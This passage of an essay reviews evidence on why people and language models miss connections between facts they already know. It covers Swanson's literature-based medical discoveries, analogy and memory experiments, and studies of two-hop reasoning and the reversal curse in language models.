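None of these links is a deduction. The arginine example comes closest, but the known effect was of arginine infused into the blood, and the hypothesis was about swallowing it. Links can also point in opposite directions. Swanson and Smalheiser found that the drug indomethacin, which some evidence suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease, could also worsen patients' cognitive problems through another effect. They therefore said they aimed to draw attention to an association worth investigating, not to prove it.

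Researchers at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial of fish oil, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They exposed the patients to cold water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47.

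The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which no other illness has caused. The researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of 11 such patients who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. If we shared out those six successes at random among the twenty patients, the fish-oil group would get at least five of them about 12 per cent of the time. (The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05, presumably from a different test.)

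Swanson's 1989 letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a preliminary report of the trial as support for his method. The trial does support it, but few people followed up the result. Wren searched for work on Raynaud's and fish oil in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) and found five papers. Three were about searching the literature by computer, one reported the Albany trial, and one had found no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a syndrome that includes it.

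### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second example, in 1988, used eleven links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involved spreading depression. Another involved epilepsy, since some researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy and others had associated epilepsy with migraine.

Each of these links is weak, so the argument depends on their combined strength. If each one multiplied the odds that magnesium matters in migraine by 1.5, eleven independent links would multiply them by about 86. But if all eleven reflect a single fact, such as magnesium's general effect on nerve cells, together they might be little stronger as evidence than one link. Swanson was also looking for links that favoured the hypothesis, which makes a long list weaker evidence than if he had come across them by accident.

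Swanson was not the first to connect magnesium with migraine. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes the earlier reports, which he had already discussed in 1988. In 1967 K. H. Simon claimed to have stopped migraine attacks with an injection of magnesium glutamate, but he gave the treatment only six sentences in a book on magnesium. In 1973 H. Vosgerau reported that the same treatment had quickly ended attacks in ten patients. Two more papers on the subject came out in 1985.

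Vosgerau put both "migraine" and "magnesium" in his title, so anyone who read the title saw the two ideas together. Yet other researchers cited his article only twice in fifteen years. In the ten years after Swanson's paper, they cited it 14 times and the two papers from 1985 another 43 times. All but two of these 57 citations came from articles that also cited Swanson.

So for those who had seen Vosgerau's article, the delay was a recognition failure. They didn't treat the claim as important, even though they had nothing to retrieve or work out. Swanson guesses that in 1973 nobody knew enough about how magnesium could affect migraine. If so, his eleven links were more useful for persuading people to take the connection seriously than for discovering it.

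Patel appears to have had this case in mind when he told Alexander about "some guy" who noticed that a lack of magnesium does something to the brain that resembles a migraine. The spreading-depression link roughly fits that description, but Patel's further claim that supplements "cured a lot of migraines" is too strong. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reported low levels in patients' brains during attacks, and by 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than twelve research groups that had found either a deficiency or a benefit from supplements. Later evidence was less clear. *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016), which pooled the results of randomised trials, described earlier findings as equivocal. In November 2025, *Magnesium supplementation for migraine prophylaxis* (2025) set out a plan for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical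 evidence, to review whether supplements prevent migraine at all.

The example also fits Patel's argument about human-sized memories less well than he thought. Swanson found the links by searching published articles with a method designed to bring separate subjects together and then judging the results, not by remembering everything he had read about magnesium.

### Wheels and carts

Patel's other example is the argument about the words for wheels and carts, which he credited to David Anthony. Its main parts are much older than Anthony's 2007 book. Scholars have recognised since the late 18th century that Sanskrit, Greek and Latin are related. In the 19th century they began to use shared words to work out how the speakers of the parent language, Proto-Indo-European, had lived. Otto Schrader argued in 1890 that these speakers came from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and Marija Gimbutas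 developed the idea with archaeological evidence in the 1950s. J. P. Mallory discussed the vocabulary of wheeled vehicles in 1989.

The argument starts from sets of words such as English "wheel", Greek "kyklos" and Sanskrit "cakra". These differ in the ways that regular sound changes predict, which suggests that each language inherited its word from the parent language and did not borrow it later. Similar sets exist for the axle and pole of a wagon. If the parent language had a word for wheel, its speakers knew about wheels. The earliest good evidence for wheeled vehicles dates from about 3500 BC, so the parent language probably had not broken up long before then. Patel included "horse" in his list, which doesn't help with the date because people could have named wild horses long before anyone tamed one.

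If the words were inherited, the conclusion nearly follows from the date of the first wheels, but critics question whether they were. The word for wheel seems to come from a root meaning "turn", so languages that had already separated could have formed similar words independently. A name can also spread along with a new invention. Defenders reply that this would have had to happen with several vehicle words, each time producing the sounds expected from inheritance. Hittite and its close relatives, spoken in ancient Turkey, have a different word for wheel. They may have split off earlier, in which case the argument dates only the break-up of the other languages.

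In 2015 two large studies of ancient DNA, one co-authored by Anthony, found that people related to the Yamnaya, herders who lived on the steppe around 3000 BC, had moved into central Europe in large numbers. Later work found steppe ancestry in South Asia too. The migrants could have brought the languages with them, but we can't determine from DNA what they spoke. The date is also still disputed. In 2023 Paul Heggarty and colleagues used a statistical analysis of vocabulary to put the first split at about 8,100 years ago, long before anyone is known to have used wheels.

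This history doesn't fit well with Alexander's guess that Anthony had at some point heard a few Indian and European words together and seen the connection. "Wheel" and "cakra" hardly sound alike, and linguists had compared them long before Anthony was born. He is an archaeologist, and the comparison that mattered was between the linguists' words and the dates of actual wagons. Archaeologists had no reliable way to date the earliest wagons until the invention of radiocarbon dating in the late 1940s. For much of the delay, then, scholars lacked a piece of evidence, which is not a failure of retrieval, derivation or recognition.

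The rest of Alexander's reply is more convincing. He told Patel that discovery seems to come from applying good heuristics, or rules of thumb, until one happens to work, and compared this to a chess engine choosing which moves to examine. Looking for the names of datable inventions is a good heuristic because it narrows thousands of words to the few worth comparing with the archaeological record.

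### The pairs that led nowhere

We know about all these cases because somebody eventually found the connection. People who compare two subjects and find nothing rarely publish that result. Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven examples from ten years' work but didn't say how many other pairs they had looked at and dropped. Seven successes would be remarkable if they had tried 20 pairs, but might show little more than patience if they had tried 20,000.

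It is common to find some B that links A to C. Wren used a computer to process nearly 13 million records of medical articles and connected any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. In such a network, he explains, almost any term has an indirect link to most of the others. When he ranked terms by how many connections they shared with migraine, magnesium came 166th. In the list for Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. The top terms tended to be very general, such as "blood" and "females". Someone working down these lists would have had to judge, and mostly reject, a great many candidates before reaching magnesium or fish oil.

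Swanson began a count in a pilot study that ill health kept him from finishing. He paired 18 substances with 47 diseases, most of them chosen at random, and searched for articles from 1965 to 1987 that mentioned both. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs. The standard index of medical terms he used allowed for more than 300 million such pairs, and a researcher who spent an hour on each would need about 150,000 years of full-time work. But he could not determine from the pilot how many of the 789 pairs had a useful connection, or how many a doctor had already considered and rightly dismissed.

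The same gap in the record makes it hard to judge the role of co-activation. If a neurologist read about magnesium in the morning, saw a migraine patient in the afternoon and noticed no connection, there would be no record of the miss. To count such cases, researchers have to show both items to a group and record how many people miss the link.

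## Experiments on people who hold the pieces but do not combine them

The best-known experiments on missed connections use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, where their combined effect destroys it.

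### The general and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress with roads leading out in all directions. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

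In one experiment, 47 undergraduates read this story and were told it might help them with the tumour problem. Of them, 76 per cent thought of sending rays from several directions, compared with 8 per cent of 50 students who read no story. The students could look back at the story as they worked, so the result mainly shows that people can use such an analogy once someone points it out.

To test whether people would notice the connection themselves, Gick and Holyoak asked 27 students to memorise three stories, supposedly for a study of recall. After a short break, the students got the tumour problem. For 12 of them, the instructions included a note that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 students who didn't get this note found it, and 2 of those 3 gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories.

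The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 points. All 27 students remembered that the roads ran out like spokes, a detail that several people in an earlier experiment had found useful in reaching the answer.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers often use hints in this way to study retrieval. The students with the hint still had to pick the right story, match the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, and adapt the general's plan. Nearly all of them managed this, so they were capable of the derivation. The students without the hint had the same story in memory and presumably the same ability, so the main thing they lacked was the idea of consulting it or, in terms of fragmentation, access to it while solving a problem.

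Robert Weisberg and colleagues reported a similar result in 1978, using another of Duncker's puzzles. Their participants had to fix a candle to a wall, which one can do by emptying a box of tacks and using the box as a shelf. Some had just memorised word pairs, one of which was "candle" and "box". This helped only if the experimenter told them that one of the pairs was relevant.

A hint brings the story to mind, but it also tells people that there is a connection to find. Gick and Holyoak's last experiment comes closer to testing co-activation alone. Twenty students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, then read and recalled the general's story as an apparently separate task, and then went back to the problem. Two had solved it before seeing the story. Of the other 18, seven solved it on returning to it, six more did so after a hint, and five never did. So 11 people didn't make the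 connection without a hint, even though they had been struggling with the problem minutes before they read its solution in another form.

### What helps people notice

According to Pedone (2001), about 10 per cent of people in the early work solved the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solved it with the story alone, and roughly another 50 per cent solved it after the hint. Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect of the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that people given a hint to use the story were significantly better at finding the matching solution than people given none.

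Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, ran the test online with 128 students in Spain. The students summarised the story, spent about five minutes on something unrelated, and then got the tumour problem. Only 5 per cent of those who read the standard version solved it before the hint. After the hint, the total was 36 per cent, much lower than in 1980, although 92 per cent of the students had correctly summarised the general's problem and solution.

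Most of these students understood the story and knew it was relevant, but still couldn't turn it into an answer. Part of their difficulty was deriving the solution. Novick and Holyoak distinguish mapping, or finding which parts of two problems correspond, from adapting a solution once the parts are matched. For example, a general can divide an army by giving orders, but a doctor with one ray machine may have to think of using several.

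Comparing two examples can make people more likely to notice the link to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, added a second story, in which a fire chief puts out a fire by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at once. Students who read both stories and described what the stories had in common solved the tumour problem more often than students who read only one.

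Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing the stories helps more than just reading both. Among students who read both, 47 per cent of those who compared them solved the problem without a hint, against 16 per cent of those who summarised each one. After the hint, the totals were 68 and 74 per cent. Comparing the stories therefore helped students think of using them, but didn't make the solution easier to work out.

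This benefit did not last. In a second experiment with 97 students, unprompted solutions fell to about 10 per cent after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, the rate expected from people who had read no story. Catrambone and Holyoak got better results after a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about the features that mattered, and slightly rewording the tumour problem to emphasise one of them.

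Hashemi and Tubau found a simpler method. They asked 40 students to read the standard story and invent another problem that could be solved in the same way, and 63 per cent then solved the tumour problem without a hint. That is far higher than 5 per cent, but the two figures come from separate studies. Students may also have inferred from the task that the experiment was about analogies, which would make the task partly a hint.

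| Study | What people did with the material | People | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gick and Holyoak, 1980 | Memorised one story | 17 | 41% | 76% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | Compared two stories | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Catrambone and Holyoak | Compared two stories, solved a week later | 15 | 7% | 47% |
| Hashemi and Tubau | Summarised one story | 64 | 5% | 36% |
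| Hashemi and Tubau | Invented a similar problem | 40 | 63% | 75% |

### Analogies outside the laboratory

These results seem to conflict with everyday experience, since people often use analogies. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories to see how scientists think at work. In *How scientists think*, he counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, or about six per meeting. He counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea.

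Dunbar and Blanchette add in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists often relied on structural similarities, meaning shared relations such as cause and effect. People in experiments more often rely on surface similarities, such as two stories both being about soldiers. Dunbar attributes this to the arbitrary material used in experiments, which people read passively and have no reason to think about deeply.

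One reply is that the scientists' analogies mostly connected neighbouring subjects, which are much closer together than a fortress and a tumour. One of Dunbar's examples compares the Ebola and herpes viruses. Chan, Paletz and Schunn (2012) note that Dunbar's scientists tended to draw on the same organism when they suspected a flaw in an experiment, and on other organisms when working out a new explanation. Very few of the analogies came from outside biology.

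A recording of a meeting also contains only the analogies that somebody made, so Dunbar could not count the times when a biologist knew something relevant and didn't think of it. The medical cases had the same limitation. Meetings also bring together people with different memories, so a group may find a link that most of its members would have missed.

Dunbar found that the scientists often couldn't remember the steps by which an idea had developed. That is good reason to distrust stories about how a discovery happened, including Alexander's guess that David Anthony had at some point come across Indian and European words together.

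*Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives Dunbar's objection more support. Students in Geneva read short descriptions of everyday events and said whether each one brought a memory to mind. One description was of somebody who resolved to knit every day and gave up after three days. A student might remember another failed attempt at knitting, a knitted jumper, or a resolution to go to the gym that lasted a week.

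When the descriptions used unusual combinations, such as knitting and a broken resolution, 81 students reported 311 memories. Of these, 211 shared only the description's structure and 16 shared only its subject. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had used typical combinations, such as giving up on the gym, and 319 of the 502 memories were similar to the description in both structure and subject.

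So people can recall distant analogies when a familiar idea, such as giving up on a resolution, covers both events. The tumour problem is harder partly because few people already have a concept of forces converging on a target. But the students in Geneva had a kind of hint, because they knew to watch for memories, and the researchers couldn't count relevant memories that the students failed to recall. *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (2024) describes mixed results from other experiments on everyday and public events and concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus.

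### How much fits in mind at once

Even if people thought of every relevant item, they couldn't hold them all in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that this figure is inflated because people group items and silently repeat them. He estimated that most adults can hold about four items when experimenters prevent both, though a familiar group such as "BBC" may count as one item.

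Four items form only six pairs, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words contains about 200 million. Alexander's four words would fill working memory. Some researchers, including Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays, doubt that working memory has a fixed number of places. They think people divide a limited resource among however many items they are holding. On either view, a person can compare very little at a time.

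Relating items to one another is harder than remembering them. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in 2005 with graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on several others. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for chocolate than for carrot. That difference might depend on whether the cakes have icing. To describe such a pattern correctly, a reader has to consider all the variables together.

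The participants were academics and graduate students with experience of statistical graphs. Their speed and accuracy fell sharply when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The graphs were in front of them, so they didn't need to recall anything. These were derivation failures caused by the number of variables they had to relate.

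This helps answer Schwarz's question of why people combine two or three facts easily but fail with seven or eight. They may run out of working memory unless they can work in stages or group several facts into one. A chess master, for example, can treat a familiar arrangement of five pieces as a single item.

### Facts learned at different times

Psychologists use associative-inference experiments to test whether people combine facts they learned separately. A participant learns that A goes with B, and later that B goes with C. For example, A and C might be a face and an object that each appeared with the same picture of a house, B. The experimenter then asks which object goes with the face, although the two have never appeared together. Researchers have since given language models much the same test with pairs of facts.

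People could make the link when they learn the second pair, if seeing B again reminds them of A. Or they could store the two pairs separately and combine them only when somebody asks. In the second case, they would not see the link until somebody asked, even if they had known both facts for years.

Some people seem to combine the pieces while they are learning them. In 2008 Daphna Shohamy and Anthony Wagner taught people overlapping pairs of faces and scenes while scanning their brains. Those who were good at the untaught combinations answered them about as quickly as the pairs they had learned, and activity in their hippocampus (a part of the brain important for memory) had increased during learning. In 2012 Dagmar Zeithamova, April Dominick and Alison Preston found signs in brain scans that people were reactivating their memory of A while they studied B and C. The stronger these signs were,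 the better people later linked A with C.

Other evidence suggests that people combine memories when a question requires it. In 2017, Alexis Carpenter and Daniel Schacter showed participants pairs of scenes in which different people appeared with the same object. After correctly linking the two people, participants were more likely to confuse details of the scenes, such as the furniture in the background. They did not make these extra errors if the memory test came before the question about the link. The question therefore seems to have made them mix the memories.

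Age may matter too. Margaret Schlichting and colleagues reported in 2022 that adults brought the earlier pair to mind throughout learning, adolescents only briefly, and children not at all. They concluded that children and adolescents keep the memories separate and consult each one when they have to answer.

These experiments use short sessions, and researchers usually ask participants about the missing link. In 2010, Patricia Bauer and Priscilla San Souci ran one with real facts. Children heard in one story that dolphins live in groups called pods, and in another that dolphins talk by clicking and squeaking. When asked how a pod talks, six-year-olds worked out the answer about two-thirds of the time and four-year-olds about one time in eight. The experiment didn't measure how many of the six-year-olds would have wondered how pods talk without being asked.

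The shared element B matters because it can remind a person of one fact when they encounter the other. A child who hears about dolphins again may remember the earlier story. The general and the doctor have similar plans but no such shared element. Alexander's words share the noun "hap", which most speakers have never learned.

### Missing what is in plain view

Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, gives participants all the information they need to make an inference. They see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of the four: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

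Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the right cards are E and 7. The 4 can't break it, whatever is on the back. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 59 of 128 students chose E and 4, 42 chose only E, and just 5 chose E and 7.

In another study, Wason and Johnson-Laird let participants see the backs of the cards. Some agreed that a 7 with a vowel on its other side proved the rule false, but still insisted that they hadn't needed to choose the 7. So people can fail to figure out that they need a card even when they have just checked that it disproves the rule.

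The task can become easy when the rule is about a different subject. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Almost three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved the version with letters and numbers. Both versions had four cards and one rule, so the amount of information didn't cause the difficulty. In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird reviewed 228 experiments and confirmed that people do much better with rules about what is allowed.

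Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice of E and 4 is sensible. To test whether eating a certain mushroom makes people ill, a doctor would question people who ate it and people who are ill. She wouldn't question everyone who is well, because there are too many of them and most would tell her nothing useful. This explains the habit well, but Wason's rule was about only four cards, and turning over the 4 can't help test it.

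Readers can also overlook an error in a sentence when they know the correct version. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Although the participants knew that the ark was Noah's, and had been warned to look out for such errors, 81 per cent answered "two". People rarely made this mistake when the question named Nixon instead, so they were not simply ignoring the name. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the swap when they read quickly. In 2021 Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach found that people still made this kind of mistake when they could earn money for correct answers.

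The reader considers "Moses" and "ark" together because both are in the question, but she doesn't check them against what she knows. The fact that would expose the error is in her long-term memory, so this is partly a retrieval failure. The example also raises doubts about a common way of testing for connections, because someone may read two items in one sentence, understand both, and never ask whether they fit together.

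### Splitting words without noticing

Experiments on reading show that the mind can connect two words without the reader knowing it. In 2004 Kathleen Rastle, Matthew Davis and Boris New showed people a word for 42 milliseconds, too briefly for most of them to notice it. A second word followed immediately in capitals, and people pressed a key to show whether it was a real word. They responded about 27 milliseconds faster to CLEAN after "cleaner" than after an unrelated word.

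They also responded about 22 milliseconds faster to CORN after "corner", although a corner has nothing to do with corn. The gain for BROTH after "brothel" was only about 4 milliseconds. The difference is that "-er" is a common ending in English and "-el" is not. Rastle and colleagues concluded that readers automatically split off anything that looks like an ending before taking the word's meaning into account.

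Laurie Feldman and colleagues disputed the last part of this in 2009. In their experiments, pairs related in meaning, such as "sneaky" and "sneak", gave a larger benefit than pairs that only looked related, such as "sneaker" and "sneak", so they argued that meaning has an effect from the beginning. Both sides agree that readers respond to the parts of a word very quickly and without trying.

If readers do this with "hapless", they have always split it into "hap" and "-less". They may even split "happy", because later work by Samantha McCormick, Rastle and Davis found that a doubled consonant, as in "dropper", doesn't prevent the split. But few speakers have a meaning for "hap", so splitting the word gives them no meaning to think about.

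The process also does not reliably show where words come from. It connects "corner" with "corn", the grain, but "corner" comes from the Latin "cornu", meaning "horn". A reader who became aware of every such split would find a few true etymologies but would have to reject many false ones.

### Solutions that arrive after a break

People often report that a solution came to them after they stopped working on a problem. Psychologists call this incubation. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies comparing people who took a break with people who worked without one. On average, the break improved performance by about 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 61 per cent of those who didn't.

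The benefit was larger for tasks that required many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick, than for puzzles with one answer. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. None of Gick and Holyoak's ten control participants solved the tumour problem after a break with an unrelated story, but that is a small group.

The dispute is about what happens during the break. If the mind goes on combining ideas below awareness, as Gwern suggests, people can find connections without deliberately thinking of both items. But during a break people could also recover from tiredness, forget a wrong approach they were stuck on, or come across a clue. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people hidden clues to unsolved puzzles while they worked on other tasks. People used some of these clues without being told about them, which supports the view that chance encounters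 with clues produce some incubation effects.

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the strongest claims for unconscious work in 2006. They reported that people chose better between cars with many features when they were distracted before deciding than when they thought about the choice. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in an experiment with 399 people, and concluded from a review of earlier studies that the effect was probably not real. But choosing a car is different from solving a puzzle, so this doesn't settle the question about incubation.

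Research on sleep gives better but inconsistent evidence. In 2019 Kristin Sanders and colleagues gave 57 people puzzles in the evening, each with its own sound. During the night, they played the sounds for half of the puzzles that each person had failed to solve. The next morning, people solved 32 per cent of these puzzles and 21 per cent of the other unsolved ones. The sounds probably reactivated memories of the puzzles, but this may only have helped people remember those puzzles better and then solve them after waking.

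In 2021, Célia Lacaux and colleagues gave 103 people number problems with a hidden shortcut. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep during a break, 83 per cent found the shortcut, compared with 30 per cent of those who stayed awake. The advantage disappeared for people who slept more deeply. But in 2025, Anika Löwe and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different task. The insight came to 86 per cent of people who reached the deeper stage, 64 per cent of those who slept only lightly, and 56 per cent of those who stayed awake. Sleep may help people notice hidden patterns, but the two experiments point to different stages.

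### What this means for co-activation

None of these experiments shows anyone finding a connection before both items were active in some form. So the claim that co-activation is necessary remains plausible, partly because it is hard to test.

People can sometimes supply the second item themselves, so Alexander's stronger suggestion, that somebody has to push the connection in front of you, is wrong as a general rule. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the story about the general without help. In the associative-inference studies, a shared picture was enough to bring back an earlier memory. The first item is likely to remind people of the second when the two share a visible element or fit an idea they already use.

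Co-activation is clearly not always enough. The statistical graphs and Wason's cards gave people all the information they needed, and many still failed. For easier links, whether co-activation is enough depends on what else people have been told. In the 1980 experiment with three stories, a hint raised success from 20 to 92 per cent, but the students who got it knew they should look for a connection. When students read the story between two attempts at the problem without such a hint, fewer than half of those who had not already found the solution went on to find it.

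A researcher could test Alexander's example by showing one group "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" in a list without comment, and asking another group whether the same four words are related. If many more people in the second group suspected a common origin, the difference would measure how much the question helps people suspect the connection, beyond seeing the words side by side.

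## Experiments on language models that learned two facts separately

Researchers have tested language models in much the same way as the children who heard two stories about dolphins. They ask a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", which takes two facts to answer: whom Russ married and where that person was born. The spouse, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that connects the two facts.

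A model that writes a chain of thought can name the spouse first and then recall the birthplace. If it has to answer immediately, the spouse's name never appears in its context, so a right answer suggests that the network combined the two facts internally.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that combined two facts, such as what the calling code is for Frida Kahlo's birthplace, and also asked for each fact separately. They used the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model got the combined question wrong when it had both separate facts right. The gap was about 40 per cent and did not shrink as the models grew, even though larger models got more of the single facts right.

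Later results are mostly similar. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that increasing a model's size does not close the gap by itself. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models had learned almost every fact in a set of twenty two-hop chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. They typically stopped halfway, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. *Omanic* (2026) reports only about 60 per cent accuracy on multi-hop questions for which the model had answered every component question correctly.

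These figures may exaggerate the problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a sub-question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. It might give the right date for the invention of the telephone, then a different date when the question is reworded. The paper therefore counts an error only if the model states each fact consistently across rewordings and answers each sub-question correctly when asked separately. On 390 questions about times and dates, some errors still met both conditions. Training on chains of one length removed most of these errors at that length but helped little with neighbouring lengths, so the models seem to have learned a particular kind of combination rather than a general skill.

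### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse*, a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, describes a failure that involves only one fact. A model that learns in training that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany may be unable to answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" It may give his name no higher probability than a random name. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but it named the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. Models can infer the reversed fact when the original sentence is in the prompt.

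The test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, "a robin is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a robin. But only one person was the ninth Chancellor, so in that case the model has missed an immediate consequence of something it knows.

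*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to word order. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, and a sentence that begins with "Olaf Scholz" doesn't train them to produce his name when given his office. When training included facts in both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions.

Some other training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods help with reversal only if the model has to predict the name that normally comes first. They also found little sign that the successful models stored one fact usable in both directions. The models seemed to store each direction as a separate entry. So a model that passes a reversal test may have learned two facts without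 deducing one from the other.

### Training on invented facts

When a test uses real facts, it is hard to tell whether a model has combined them. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" because many pages mention her with the song. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 couples. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

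The researchers taught the facts to four models by fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a small, specialised set of texts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters (weights). For 450 of the couples, the training included both of the single facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243 couples, it included only the single facts, always in separate documents. Every question appeared in thirty wordings, which brought the training data to 68,580 pairs of questions and answers.

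Balesni and colleagues then asked the two-hop questions about those 243 couples. The models recalled the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A model could score zero even if it gave the right city a high probability, as long as it gave another city a slightly higher one. The researchers checked for this in the Llama and Qwen models by comparing the probability of the right answers with the probability of answers shuffled at random among the questions. The two were almost the same throughout training. Two attempts to improve the Llama model's performance by changing how it stored and processed the facts internally also failed.

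This is a retrieval failure by the definitions used here. The model has both facts, and its written reasoning shows that it can draw the conclusion, but it doesn't combine them when it has to answer immediately.

Balesni and colleagues then made the task easier for Llama in two ways. First, they repeated the training with both facts about a couple in the same document, one after the other. Second, they skipped the training and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. In both cases, the model now answered some of the questions without writing out its steps.

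Remarks about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts did little to reduce the benefit of having both facts in one document. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, though the model still assigned somewhat higher probability to the right cities than to random ones.

| Where the model had the two facts | Answers without written steps |
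|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Some correct |
| The same, with facts about ten other couples in between | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Some correct |
| One invented, one known from earlier training | About 20% correct |

The same-document result doesn't establish that a model has to meet two facts together before it can connect them, because the model may not be connecting them at all. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in one document, the model can learn to predict the city directly from the name, without going through Hay. It would then have memorised an association that the document's writer supplied. The prompt result is better evidence, because the model had no chance to memorise the association.

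### One new fact and one old one

The last row of the table counts against the simple conclusion. In that experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only one fact of each pair and taught it to Llama, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned the other fact in its original training, for example that Martin Odersky created Scala. Because Nadia is fictional, no document had mentioned her and Odersky together.

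Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the old facts about 65 per cent of the time. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions. If it succeeded only when it knew the old fact, it combined the two facts in about 30 per cent of those cases. Accuracy varied widely with the kind of fact.

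The model combined two facts that had never appeared in the same document, without writing down the term that links them, so co-activation in the text is not strictly necessary. Something like co-activation may still have happened inside the network, much as a picture of a house reactivated the memory of a face in the experiments on people.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why models can combine a fine-tuned fact with one from their original training but not with another fine-tuned fact. An obvious guess, that fine-tuning stores facts in a less usable form than the original training does, doesn't explain this difference. The researchers also warn that the models' failures with invented facts may be partly due to the artificial way those facts were taught.

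They also tested 19 commercial and open models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, on questions about real people, places and works. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts. The models did worse without writing out their steps, and many then scored zero in most question categories. The gap seemed to narrow in larger models, though some of their right answers may have come from memory.

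### Putting related articles together in training

Developers usually train a model on text sequences of a fixed length, and they pack several documents into each sequence to save computing time. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) tested how packing affects a model's later ability to combine information from different documents. The researchers further trained three open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two question sets in which each question requires information from more than one article.

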